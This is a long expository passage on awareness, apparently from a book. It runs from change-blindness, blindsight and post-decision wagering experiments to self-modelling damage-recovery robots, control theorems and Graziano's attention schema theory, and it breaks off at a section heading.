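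The basketball experiment does not settle the matter, because it tested memory only for the old state. Stephen Mitroff, Simons and Levin therefore tested memory for both the old and new states on the same trial, in an experiment published in 2004. Observers saw several line drawings of objects for a second, a blank for 350 milliseconds, and then the drawings again for a second, usually with one object replaced. They then had to choose which object in a pair had been on the screen. One pair contained the old object and another contained the new one, each alongside a drawing they had not seen. They also said whether they had noticed a change.

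To keep observers from being too cautious, the experimenters told them to report a change if they had any idea where it was, even if they could not say what it was. Observers detected about two-thirds of the changes in the first version of the experiment. The table gives their choices on the trials where they reported no change.

| Version | Old object chosen correctly | New object chosen correctly | Both correct | Most that one memory per trial would allow |
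|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% | 73.4% | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 63.1% | 75.6% | 48.5% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 74.2% | 42.7% | 40.3% |

Chance is 50% for each choice, so observers remembered something about both objects. But they might have remembered only the old one on some trials and only the new one on others. The last column allows for this. In version 2, observers chose wrongly between the old object and its partner 37% of the time. Someone who guesses is as often right as wrong, so another 37% of their answers were lucky, which leaves 26% that came from memory. The same calculation gives 51% for the new object. If observers could never hold both memories, they had neither on the remaining 23% of trials. They would then get both answers right on half of the trials with one memory and on a quarter of the trials with none:

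½ × (26% + 51%) + ¼ × 23% ≈ 44%

They got both right on 48.5%. The difference was statistically significant in all three versions, and it is smaller than the share of missed changes on which observers held both memories. Let b be that share. If the totals of 26% and 51% stay fixed, each such trial replaces one trial with only the old memory and one with only the new, and adds one trial with neither. The expected score therefore rises by b − ½b − ½b + ¼b, or a quarter of b. A gap of four points implies that observers held both memories on about 16% of the missed changes in version 2, and the smaller gaps imply 9 or 10% in the other two versions. These estimates are rough because they assume that memory for an object is all or nothing. Failed comparisons therefore explain some missed changes, but only a minority.

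Memory of the old object was also fragile. In version 3, observers had to say, before choosing between the objects, whether they had noticed a change, and their accuracy about the old object on missed changes fell from 63% to 56%.

Mitroff, Simons and Levin admitted that observers might have half noticed some of the changes they denied noticing, but this could not easily explain the whole result. The same arithmetic implies that observers held both memories for 45 to 50% of the changes they did report. If they held both memories on "missed" trials only because they had really noticed the change, they must have mislabelled between a fifth and a third of those trials, despite being told to report a change on slight evidence.

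### Awareness of things and awareness of facts

The observers in this experiment seem to have been aware of both the old object and the new one, but not aware that one had replaced the other. Dretske had drawn this distinction in "Conscious Experience" (1993), where he called awareness of an object thing-awareness and awareness that something is the case fact-awareness. He returned to the topic in "Change Blindness" (2004). His later paper "What We See" gives the example of two people, one of them a gardener, looking at the same daffodil in the same light. It looks the same to both, but only the gardener sees that it is a daffodil.

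According to Dretske, descriptions of change blindness often go wrong because "the difference" between two scenes can mean either a thing or a fact. If a chimney appears in only one of two pictures, "the difference" can mean the chimney itself or the fact that the pictures differ. Someone who fails to see that the pictures differ may still have seen the chimney. Concluding that she didn't see it treats her ignorance of the fact as a kind of blindness.

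In another of his examples, Clyde steps outside a party to smoke and watches Carol leave, then Susan, then George, and so on until the house is empty. He knows that Carol has left, that Susan has left, and so on for each guest, but he doesn't know that everyone has left, because he doesn't know that these were all the guests. He saw every departure, so the problem isn't that his glimpses were too brief, and watching more closely would not help him.

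Dretske also tried to show that people can have different experiences without knowing that they differ. In a quick glance at a row of thirteen grey balls, you can tell whether any of them is black, and you can do the same with a row of twelve. He argued that you must have seen all thirteen balls and all twelve, even if you never notice that one row is longer. That does not follow, because a visual system might contain a detector that reacts to any black patch anywhere. If it did not react, you could tell that no ball was black without having seen each one. However, the distinction between things and facts does not depend on this argument.

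We can express the distinction in bits for the warehouse robot. Suppose the aisle is blocked on half of all days, independently of the day before, and the robot keeps an accurate map for Monday and another for Tuesday. Neither map alone gives any information about whether the aisle changed, because whatever it shows, the aisle was equally likely to be open or blocked on the other day. Together the maps give one bit, which is all the information there is about whether it changed. The robot has this information, but it is spread over two files, and nothing in either file alone varies with whether the aisle changed.

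A program that compares the two maps produces a single state, "changed" or "unchanged", that the planner or the radio can use directly, though it adds no information beyond what the maps already contain. Until something makes this comparison, the robot may be aware of the pallet, if it is aware of anything, but it is not aware that the aisle has changed. A robot that has overwritten Monday's map can no longer make the comparison.

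So being aware of a change as a change requires a comparison. The robot need not make the comparison itself, since a dispatcher could tell it that the aisle has changed, but the dispatcher or somebody else must have made it. A comparison is not enough, though, since the maintenance program makes one and sets a flag that no other program reads. People may likewise make comparisons without becoming aware of the results. Some experimenters have reported that people who notice no change still do better than chance at saying where it was. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri tested claims of this kind against strict criteria and found them unconvincing. For instance, a person asked which of two objects changed may consciously remember that one of them stayed the same, and choose the other.

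### Correct responses to unseen things

In change blindness, people have visual information that they don't use, whereas people with blindsight use such information, at least when someone asks them to, but deny having it.

Signals from the eyes go mainly to the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain. Damage to this area on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field, whichever eye is open. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient, DB, who had lost the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex. The researchers flashed lights in the blind area and asked him to reach for the place where he guessed they had been. They also asked him to guess whether a line was horizontal or vertical, and whether a shape was an X or an O. DB said he saw nothing, but he did far better than chance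 and was astonished to learn his results. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight.

Another patient, GY, lost most of his left visual cortex in an accident when he was eight. Weiskrantz tested him with what he called commentary keys. GY pressed one of two keys to report which way a spot had moved in his blind area, then one of two others to report whether he had been aware of anything. He often got the direction right on trials where he pressed the "not aware" key. With fast or high-contrast movement he tended to press the "aware" key, though he insisted that this was not like seeing. The extra keys let an experimenter check, trial by trial, whether correct responses and reported awareness occur together.

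Similar behaviour in monkeys, which can't use words, suggests that blindsight is more than an odd use of the word "see" by patients. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published an experiment with monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could reliably touch the place where a light had flashed in the blind half of their visual field. Cowey and Stoerig then taught them a second task, in which many trials had no light and the monkeys earned a reward on those trials by pressing a separate panel. When a light occasionally appeared in the blind half, the monkeys nearly always pressed this panel, so they classed as blank the same kind of light that they could locate.

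The warehouse robot could have an equivalent fault even if its steering and its status-report program both worked properly. The steering might avoid the pallet every time, while the program, which receives no signal from the steering, records that the aisle is clear.

### Block's superblindsight

Block's *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1995) used blindsight to separate experience from access consciousness, which is the availability of a state's content for reasoning and action. Speech is the most convenient sign of access, but Block did not require it, since he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

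People with ordinary blindsight cannot freely use information from their blind field. A thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water there, although he might guess correctly that it is there if asked. Some theorists had inferred from such cases that the function of experience must be to let people use information freely. Block called this a confusion, because the patient lacks access as well as experience, and the lack of access already explains why he leaves the glass alone. The example therefore cannot show that experience contributes anything.

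To separate the two, Block imagined a patient who learns to prompt himself. At first he asks himself whether there is an X or an O in his blind field and guesses. After enough practice the guess comes without the question, and he simply knows that there is an X on the left, much as a person may know the time without looking at a clock. He can mention the X, reason about it and walk over to it, but he says that knowing about it this way is quite different from seeing an X on his good side. Block called this superblindsight and did not claim that any real patient has it.

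In the functional sense, the superblindsight patient is aware of the X and the ordinary blindsight patient is not. Both answer correctly when asked, but only the superblindsight patient can use the information without being asked. We can likewise ask whether a machine uses information only when an outside request triggers it, or also when its own goals make the information relevant.

Dennett objected that superblindsight seems conceivable only because it involves so little information. If a patient learned as much from his blind side as from his good side, including colours, textures and distances, and acted on it as easily, it would be hard to say what his blind side still lacked. Block had deliberately limited his example to a few simple shapes. The dispute is about experience, and both could agree that the imagined patient has access to the X.

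### Weak vision and cautious answers

All of this assumes that patients are unaware when they say they are. In a 2021 paper in *Psychological Review*, the philosopher Ian Phillips argued instead that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, and that patients deny seeing anything because they are cautious about what they count as seeing. GY, for example, has sometimes described something like a dark shadow moving against a dark background.

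Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows how caution alone can produce results that look like blindsight. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. On every trial the visual system produces a number, which is the strength of the evidence for a target.
2. On trials without a target, this number varies around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
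3. On trials with a target, it varies around a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures the person's sensitivity. Suppose that d′ is 1.
4. The person reports a target only when the number exceeds a threshold. Suppose that this person is very cautious and sets it at 2.5.

A target produces evidence of 1 on average, so the evidence has to be 1.5 standard deviations above its average to pass the threshold. The person therefore reports a target on about 7% of trials that have one and 0.6% of trials that don't. An observer would conclude from these reports that the person was almost blind.

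Now the experimenter presents a target in one of two places and asks the person to choose. The person doesn't need a threshold and can just pick the place with the higher number. The target's number exceeds the other by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, and the choice is correct whenever this difference is positive. The probability of that is Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. So the same person misses 93% of the targets when reporting but gets 76% right when choosing, even though there is only one kind of signal and no separate unconscious channel.

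We can also use reports to test whether caution is the whole explanation. The rates of 7% and 0.6% give a d′ of 1, which predicts 76% correct in the forced choice. If the person got 90% right instead, the forced choice would imply a d′ of about 1.8, and no threshold could account for the difference. Azzopardi and Cowey made this comparison with GY in 1997. For stationary patterns, he was more sensitive when he chose between two alternatives than when he said yes or no. People with normal vision who looked at faint patterns showed no such gap. However, the calculation depends on the shape of the two bell curves. If the evidence varies more or less with a target than without one, sensitivity can seem to differ between the two tasks when it is the same.

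Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips in the same journal. They conceded that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli. But they argued that several findings taken together are hard to explain by caution, because patients' awareness is often much worse than their ability to discriminate would suggest. In their view, this gap makes blindsight important even if awareness is not completely absent. They also pointed out that the brain may have its own threshold for treating evidence as signal rather than noise, separate from any policy about what to say. A change in that threshold could change what a person perceives.

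For a functional account, it matters whether the person can move the threshold. Suppose the experimenter pays the cautious person well for every target reported and charges little for false alarms. If she lowers her threshold to 0.5, she will report 69% of the targets and give false alarms on 31% of the blanks. In that case, the information was available to report all along, and she was withholding it. If no reward or instruction brings her reports into line with her choices, something is blocking the information from reaching the processes that produce her reports. Phillips's objection is strongest where nobody has tried to shift the threshold. It also applies to the monkeys, since lights in the blind half were rare in the second task, and an unsure animal had good reason to press the "no light" panel.

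### Bets in place of reports

Another weakness of reports is that people may understand the question differently. The encyclopedia article *Post-decision wagering* notes that even "Did you see the pattern on the screen?" and a confidence rating of 8 out of 10 can mean different things to different people. If people are asked to place a bet instead, they only have to understand how to bet.

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, tried this with GY. On each of 200 trials, he decided whether a pattern had appeared in his blind area, then bet a small or large sum on being right. He was right on about 70% of the trials but bet high on only about 48% of those, so he won less money than he could have. For example, with stakes of one or two tokens, a player who is right 70% of the time gains 160 tokens on average over 200 trials by always betting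 high, but only 120 by betting high on a random half of them.

People with undamaged brains also bet badly in some tasks. In one, they learned to tell whether strings of letters followed hidden rules. They often judged correctly but, like GY, failed to bet high when they were right. *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* concludes that the participants did not know their decisions were correct. The neuroscientist Koch, in *Betting on Consciousness*, welcomed the method because it does not force people to examine their own consciousness, and that examination might disturb what the experimenter wants to measure.

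But how confident people must be before they bet high also depends on how they feel about losing. Take a player who knows that he has exactly a 70% chance of being right, but who minds losing a token two and a half times as much as he enjoys winning one. To him a bet of two tokens is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 × 2.5, which is −0.1, and a bet of one token is worth −0.05. He will bet low every time, even though he knows he is likely to be right. Conversely, a blindsight patient who has learned from earlier experiments that his guesses are usually right could bet high on every trial without being aware of any target.

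The neuroscientist Anil Seth stated a more basic objection in the title of his reply, *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. To bet well on a decision, a person has to judge how good the decision is, which is a form of self-monitoring, or metacognition. Someone could be aware of a faint light and still not know how good their judgments about it are. This seems right, so a person who bets poorly may lack metacognition rather than awareness of the light.

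The experimenters took the lack of a reliable link between being right and betting high as a sign that awareness was absent. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) objects that their statistical test could not deal with a partial link. A player who bets high after 52% of his right answers and 44% of his wrong ones has some idea of when he is right, but 200 trials may be too few to show it.

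### Tests for machines that cannot speak

None of these methods needs language, so an engineer could use all of them on a robot. (Language models can state their confidence in words, but that raises other problems.) A robot might have one output that reports which aisle is blocked, left or right, and a second that serves as its commentary key or its bet. It could also decline a decision and call a human operator.

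Animal researchers have used opting out in this way. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture to remember. After a delay, they could take a memory test for a large reward or skip it for a small one. On other trials, they had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate when they chose the test than when they had to take it. They chose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have declined because the pictures looked difficult.

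If the robot in the signal-detection example compared the evidence from the two aisles, with the same sensitivity as before, it would be right 76% of the time when it had to decide. If it called the operator whenever the two evidence values differed by less than 1, it would decline about 42% of the decisions and be right on 86% of the rest. If it declined the same share at random, it would be right on only 76% of the rest.

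With a robot, the tester can avoid loss aversion by choosing the payoffs that the robot's software maximises. Suppose a correct high bet earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and declining earns nothing. A high bet then gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so betting high every time is no longer the best policy for a robot that is right 70% of the time overall. To gain points on average, the robot has to distinguish the decisions that are likely to be right from those that aren't.

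It can do so with very little machinery. The robot in the example needs only a second threshold on the number that already drives its choice. Even McCarthy's thermostat has something like this, because it leaves the heat as it is when the room is within a degree of the set temperature. If its metal strip is slightly unreliable, the thermostat will make fewer mistakes by acting only when the strip has bent a long way. The thermostat would pass a simple opting-out test, and so would a robot that had learned to call the operator whenever the lights were dim. A harder test would keep the lighting constant, give the robot a new kind of decision, such as whether a shelf is full, and check whether its bets were sensible from the first day.

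Another problem is that training could create the ability the test is supposed to detect. People understand an instruction to press a key when they notice a change, but an engineer would probably have to reward a robot for pressing it at the right times. A robot that overwrites its old map could not learn this, because nothing in it varies with the change. A robot with two maps that it never compares could learn it, but only by learning to compare them. To find out what the robot could do before training, the engineer would have to train it to press the key for something else, such as changes in its battery or load, then move a pallet into the aisle and see whether it presses the key.

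## Robots that recover from damage

A robot's body can change as well as its surroundings, for example when a motor burns out or a leg breaks. Sanz, Rodríguez and colleagues observe in *Towards a Theory of Awareness* (2024) that many failures of autonomous robots come from changes in the robot itself. A robot that loses a leg and keeps walking on the other five has responded to the damage, but it may not be aware of it. Two walking robots help show the difference, because one works out what has happened to its body while the other learns to walk again without finding out.

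### A robot that tests theories about its body

In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Nobody told the robot how its parts fitted together. It had to infer this from the way its body tilted when it moved, and so build a self-model, which is an internal representation of a system's own body or processing that the system uses to predict or control itself. This self-model was a physics simulation of a set of jointed limbs, and the robot built it in a loop:

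1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records the tilt of its body.
2. A program searches for self-models that would have tilted in the same way, and produces 15 candidates.
3. The program tries out possible movements on all the candidates and picks the movement on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, records the tilt, and returns to step 2 with one more observation to explain.
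5. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches for a way to make it walk forward in simulation. The real robot then performs those movements.

The third step saves the robot from wasting movements. Suppose the front leg is 10 cm long in one candidate and 20 cm in another. If both predict that raising the back legs will tilt the body by 5 degrees, the robot can't learn which is right by raising its back legs. If they predict tilts of 4 and 12 degrees when it stretches the front leg, the robot should be able to choose between them from a single reading. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not rely on hundreds of thousands of trials, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

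To test whether choosing movements by disagreement helped, the experimenters compared it with two methods that used random movements. All three used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations per run. After the first set of runs, the robot lost the lower part of one leg and started the loop again from its best self-model. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the last row of the table gives the average error in the robot's estimate of that length.

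| | Random movements first, modelling afterwards | Random movements alternating with modelling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

With 30 runs each, the difference between 13 and 8 could be chance, but the difference in the last row is too large for that. The robot then used a revised self-model to plan a new gait and moved forward again.

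The diagnosis was easier than it sounds, because after the damage the program could change only the limb sizes in its model of the robot, not the layout it had already found. It could not have diagnosed a dead motor or a sloping floor. A slope would also have produced unexpected tilt readings, but the program could have accounted for them only by changing the length of a leg in the model.

The robot could not look at its body to check the self-model, but it had a rough sign of how far to trust the model, which is a simple kind of metacognition. Across the 30 runs before the damage, the more the candidate models disagreed, the less accurate they tended to be (a correlation of 0.425). The experimenters themselves used this sign when they took the self-model for walking from the run with the most agreement.

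### A robot that looks for another way to walk

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) described a robot that recovers from damage without diagnosing it. They argued that sensors for self-monitoring are expensive and that engineers cannot foresee every way a robot might break. An injured dog, by contrast, tries different ways of limping until it finds one that hurts less. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined its gait.

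Before the robot's mission, a program built a map of possible gaits by simulating the undamaged robot. The program classified each gait by how much of the time each leg touched the ground (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). With six legs, that makes 5⁶, or 15,625, types of gait. For each type, the program kept the fastest example it found in 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer. The map held about 13,000 gaits, with a predicted speed for each.

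The robot turns to the map when its walking speed drops by more than a set amount. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures its real speed with a camera, and uses the result to correct the predictions for similar gaits. Then it chooses again, with a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when it has tried a gait that reaches at least 90% of the best speed the map still predicts. Apart from a tiny allowance for noise, the correction after the first trial is:

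new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed of the tested gait − its simulated speed)

Suppose the robot tries a gait with a simulated speed of 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. Under the settings that Cully and colleagues used, if another gait differs only in keeping one leg on the ground for 25 percentage points more of the time, its similarity to the first is 0.75, so its predicted speed falls by about 0.19. If the leg never touches the ground in one gait and always does in the other, the similarity is only 0.06, and the prediction falls by less than 0.02. One failure therefore lowers the predictions for similar gaits most, and the next trial is likely to come from elsewhere on the map.

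The table compares the results with a standard hand-designed gait, in which three legs push while the other three swing forward. The speeds after adaptation are medians of 40 runs.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
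| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and about a minute to recover. The same method worked on a robotic arm with 14 different faults, usually in less than 30 seconds. The standard gait is a weak baseline because nobody designed it for a damaged robot. A more informative baseline is a search that chose its trials in a similar way but worked directly on the 36 numbers, without a map. That search found no gait that worked, so the robot's recovery depended mostly on the map.

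The map describes an intact robot, so it can guide a damaged one only if part of the map is still accurate. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) explains the underlying assumption that behaviours which don't use the damaged parts will work much as before. A six-legged robot has many such gaits, but a robot with only one way of doing its job would have no alternative.

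### What a diagnosis is good for

Diagnosing the damage may not be worthwhile if the goal is only to get the robot walking again quickly. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) tested their own version of the 2006 algorithm on a six-legged robot after each of three kinds of damage, and it never found a working gait. A run took about 250 minutes, compared with about 20 for another of their methods, which did not diagnose the damage. In some runs the self-model got the robot's body wrong, and in others, gaits that worked in simulation made the real robot fall over or walk backwards.

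This comparison is weaker evidence against self-models than it looks. Koos and colleagues designed one of the competing methods and adapted the other, ran each method only five times per condition, and used a robot with more than twice as many motors as the original robot. Their version of the 2006 algorithm also did badly on the undamaged robot, so diagnosing damage can't have been the only problem. They thought more trials and a better simulation would help.

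Their own method also used a self-model, a simulation of the intact robot, but never updated it. Instead, the method learned to avoid gaits that behaved differently in reality than in the simulation. When a gait caused the camera to overestimate how far the robot had walked, the measurement disagreed with the simulation, so the method avoided that gait too. But after the robot lost a hind leg, it tipped over in about half of the 25 trials because the simulation no longer predicted its balance well. Koos and colleagues suggested running the 2006 algorithm in such cases to update the self-model. Diagnosis is therefore most useful when the damage is severe and permanent.

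Both robots can predict what will happen when they do something new. The robot with the map corrects its predictions for thousands of gaits it has never tried, but it predicts only how fast it will walk with each one. The diagnosing robot can use its self-model to predict how its body will move under any combination of motor commands, including ones unrelated to walking.

This matters when the task changes, for example if someone wants the robots to push a box with one leg. Once someone had added a box to the four-legged robot's existing simulation, its program could search there for a suitable movement, and the simulated leg would already have the damaged leg's length. The six-legged robot would need a new map, with measures suited to pushing. It would then need new trials to find which ways of pushing no longer work, because its corrections apply only to walking speeds. However, the 2006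 experiment tested only forward walking, so it did not demonstrate this advantage.

The self-model also makes the fault easy to report. An engineer could add a short program that reads the length of each leg from the self-model and prints "right leg shortened". The six-legged robot's map has no entry for the condition of any leg, but an engineer could still use it to guess which leg was at fault. After the robot lost its middle left leg, many of the fast gaits that remained on the map were ones that used that leg least. The robot's search uses the speed of each gait, but no process in the robot uses this overall pattern, so the system contains information about which leg is damaged without using it.

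The pattern is also ambiguous. A missing leg and a dead motor may both favour gaits that avoid the leg, though they need different repairs. Cully and colleagues also used the same procedure to adapt the robot to slopes, and nothing in it determines whether damage or the ground is slowing the robot.

The six-legged robot does not diagnose its damage, but it does better in one respect, because it keeps the comparison between old and new that awareness of a change requires. The four-legged robot revises its self-model until the leg is short, and then no longer needs the old model. It can therefore represent the leg as short without representing it as shorter than before. The six-legged robot keeps the simulated speed for every gait and adds a correction that shows how far the gait now falls short of the speed expected of an intact robot. The corrections also include any errors that were in the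 simulation from the start. An engineer could separate these errors from the effects of damage by having the robot try some of the gaits before it is damaged.

### Self-models learned from video

The four-legged robot's engineers decided in advance what kinds of body it could consider. More recent work leaves more of this to learning. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) describes robots that learn to predict their shape and movements from brief raw video of themselves, without a prior description of how their joints are connected. It reports that the robots could use the learned simulation to plan movements, detect abnormalities and recover from damage. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025. In June of that year, Hu, Boyuan Chen and Lipson published a related self-model that uses the robot's first-person view.

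A learned self-model could detect kinds of damage that no engineer has listed, but it may be harder for a person to interpret. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson considered neural networks, which they thought were more like what animals have, but chose an explicit simulation partly because a person can look at it and see whether the body is right. They also noted that a model predicting only tilt cannot be used to plan walking, which requires predictions of distance. Hu and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty of interpretation because their model predicts the robot's shape, which a person can compare with the real one.

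A robot that learns from video also has to know which of the moving things it sees is its own body. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) links this ability to a match between what a humanoid robot sees and what it senses of its own posture. Without this ability, a robot working among identical robots in a warehouse might see a neighbour's arm jam and conclude that its own arm had failed.

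### Two definitions of awareness for robots

The METATOOL project defines awareness as real-time understanding of sensory flows, a definition it took from Sanz and colleagues. In their account, a system senses when it gets information about an object, and perceives when it integrates that information into a model of the object. It understands the information when it can use the model to draw valid inferences, meaning ones that match what the object really does. Self-awareness is the same process applied to information about the system itself.

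They also distinguish understanding how an object is built, how it behaves, and what matters for the system's mission. The four-legged robot has some understanding of all three. It integrates tilt readings into a model of its body and infers from the model how to walk. The six-legged robot understands what matters for its mission, because it can predict which gaits will be fast, but it does not understand how its damaged body is built. In *Consciousness, action selection, meaning and phenomenic anticipation*, Sanz, Hernández and Sánchez-Escribano include the agent's own possibilities for action among the things it can understand, and a map of gaits records those possibilities. So on this account both robots may be aware of something, but only the four-legged robot is aware of its leg.

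If "real-time" means "soon enough for the mission", whether a robot is aware depends partly on its deadline. A rover that takes four hours to diagnose its broken leg would be aware of the damage if it had a week to spare, but not if it were standing on a crumbling slope, even though the same program would do the same thing in both places. Sanz and colleagues could accept this, since they are interested in what lets a system act properly in its situation. But then we cannot tell whether a robot is aware by examining the robot alone.

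In *Towards a Definition of Awareness for Embodied AI*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) always ask whether a system is aware of a particular thing, and they require six elements: access to information about it, attention to it, integration of the information into a model of it, action in response to it, coherence in decisions about it, and the ability to explain those decisions. The table applies these elements to the damaged leg.

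| Element | Robot with a self-model | Robot with a map of gaits |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tilt readings from the damaged body | Measured speeds of the damaged body |
| Attention | Picks movements that help identify the damage | Picks gaits that are likely to be fast |
| Integration | A single model that includes the leg's length | Corrected speeds, but no model of the leg |
| Action | Walks with a new gait | Walks with a new gait |
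| Coherence | Plans with the revised model | Avoids gaits similar to those that failed |
| Explanation | Could cite the short leg, given a program to report it | Could cite the slow trials, but not the leg |

The checklist separates the robots more clearly than the definition by Sanz and colleagues does, mainly through integration and explanation. Explanation is the most doubtful element. Abbo and colleagues want a robot to give the real reasons for a decision, not a plausible story made up afterwards, so that people can trust the system and hold someone accountable. Those are good reasons to build robots that explain themselves, but a robot could be aware of its leg without meeting people's need for explanations. A dog that has lost a leg can't explain its limp. Abbo and colleagues limit their definition to artificial systems with bodies, which excludes the dog, and they acknowledge that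 there is little empirical evidence for it so far. But if a dog can be aware without explaining itself, we need to know why a robot with the same abilities can't.

### Does every good controller contain a model?

The contrast between the two robots matters less if every successful controller has a model of what it controls. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to prove that every such controller does in their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System".

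In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if its outcomes vary little. Entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome in bits, measures this variation. Suppose that without heating or cooling, a house would be cold on half the days and hot on the other half. A controller that heats it on cold days and cools it on hot days keeps it comfortable every day, so the entropy is 0. If the controller instead tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat the house, the house is comfortable on 75% of days and cold on 25%, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits.

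Choosing at random between responses with different outcomes makes a regulator worse. If a gas heater and an electric one warm the house equally, choosing between them at random does no harm, but it adds needless complexity. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. They called such a regulator a model because it maps each state of the system to a response.

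This is a very weak sense of "model". The regulator does not need to predict anything, have an internal state that stands for the system, or even respond differently to the system's different states. If leaving a certain window open happened to keep the house at the same temperature in all weather, the window would be a perfect regulator, and hence a "model" of the weather, although its position carries no information about the weather. A controller that kept the house at a constant 40°C would also get a perfect score, because entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary. The theorem therefore does not show that the six-legged robot has a hidden diagnosis of its leg.

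In 2025, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt proved a more relevant result about agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals with many steps, and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. They showed that anyone who can see such an agent's choices can use them to recover a model of its environment, which gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. The model becomes more accurate as the agent succeeds at goals with more steps.

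The proof gives the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a robot slips on 30% of its steps on a wet floor. We ask it to take ten steps and let it choose whether its goal is to slip at most twice or more than twice. The chance of at most two slips is 38%, so a good agent chooses "more than twice". If we raise the limit to three, the chance of staying within it is 65%, so the agent now chooses "at most three". An observer who sees the switch can conclude that the robot slips on between about 26 and 35% of its steps. With 100 steps, the estimate would be much more precise.

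This theorem does not apply to either of the walking robots, since the experimenters gave each only one goal. Richens and his co-authors also showed that agents that are good only at immediate, one-step goals don't need such a model. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and that the probabilities stay fixed. A broken leg changes those probabilities. If the agent keeps choosing as before, its choices will reveal a model of its body before the damage. The theorem doesn't explain how an agent would find out that this model is out of date.

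Even when the theorem applies, the agent may not be able to use the recovered model as the observer can. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and state would satisfy the theorem. The observer could work out from the table how often the robot slips, although no entry represents that rate. For the robot to use the rate, it would need something like the observer's method. It would have to look up imaginary goals in its own table without carrying out the actions, work out the rate from those actions, and pass it to a process that could, for instance, print a warning or order new rubber feet.

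The robot in the example already makes some use of the information. It takes account of how often it slips when choosing between goals, and it chooses well across a very wide range of them. A newly hatched cuckoo can do far less with the reason for its behaviour. Someone who thinks awareness is availability for guiding action could reasonably count the robot's use of the information as awareness. But the theorem guarantees good choices only for goals about the states the agent will pass through. Stating the slip rate is not such a goal, so an agent could satisfy the theorem without being able to tell anyone why it avoids the wet floor.

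It is easier to tell whether the four-legged robot uses its self-model, because the robot's own program runs the model to plan a gait. An engineer could test this by changing a leg's length in the self-model without changing the real leg. If the robot then planned a limp for an undamaged leg, we would know that it was using the model.

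## Agents that model their own attention

A system can have a model of its own attention, just as the four-legged robot had a model of its legs. Attention is the process that selects some of a system's information for deeper processing. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, thinks that the human brain has such a model and that people say they are aware of things because of what it contains. He and his colleagues call the model an attention schema. According to their theory, which dates from 2011, awareness differs from having information and from responding to it because awareness is the system's simplified model of its own attention.

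### From attending to "I am aware"

Webb and Graziano (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, set out the steps that lead to a report of awareness. For a forklift driver who sees a pallet, they would be:

1. The driver's brain encodes the pallet, the shelves and a passing colleague, and these representations compete for limited processing.
2. The pallet wins, and the brain processes it deeply. The driver is now attending to the pallet.
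3. The brain constructs a simplified model of this attending. It represents the pallet as wooden, as ten metres away, and also as something the driver is attending to.
4. The driver reports being aware of the pallet, because the processes behind thought and speech draw on this model.

*Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) compares the third step with the brain's model of the arm. You can say where your arm is with your eyes closed because thought and speech have access to that model. The model leaves out the muscle attachments, which you don't need to know about to move. By contrast, nobody can tell by introspection how blood is flowing through their brain, because the brain seems to have no model of it that thought can use. A process can therefore go on in the brain without the person knowing about it, and the same would be true of attention if the brain had no model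 of it.

The attention schema leaves out details such as neurons and competing signals. It describes attention as something without physical parts that can move from one object to another and take hold of each. Graziano thinks this is why people believe they have a nonphysical inner experience. He would rather call the schema a caricature than an illusion, since it depicts a real process.

The attention schema contains no information about the pallet itself. In the sentence "I am aware of the pallet", the schema supplies only "am aware of", while other models supply "I" and "the pallet".

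### Attending to a change without being aware of it

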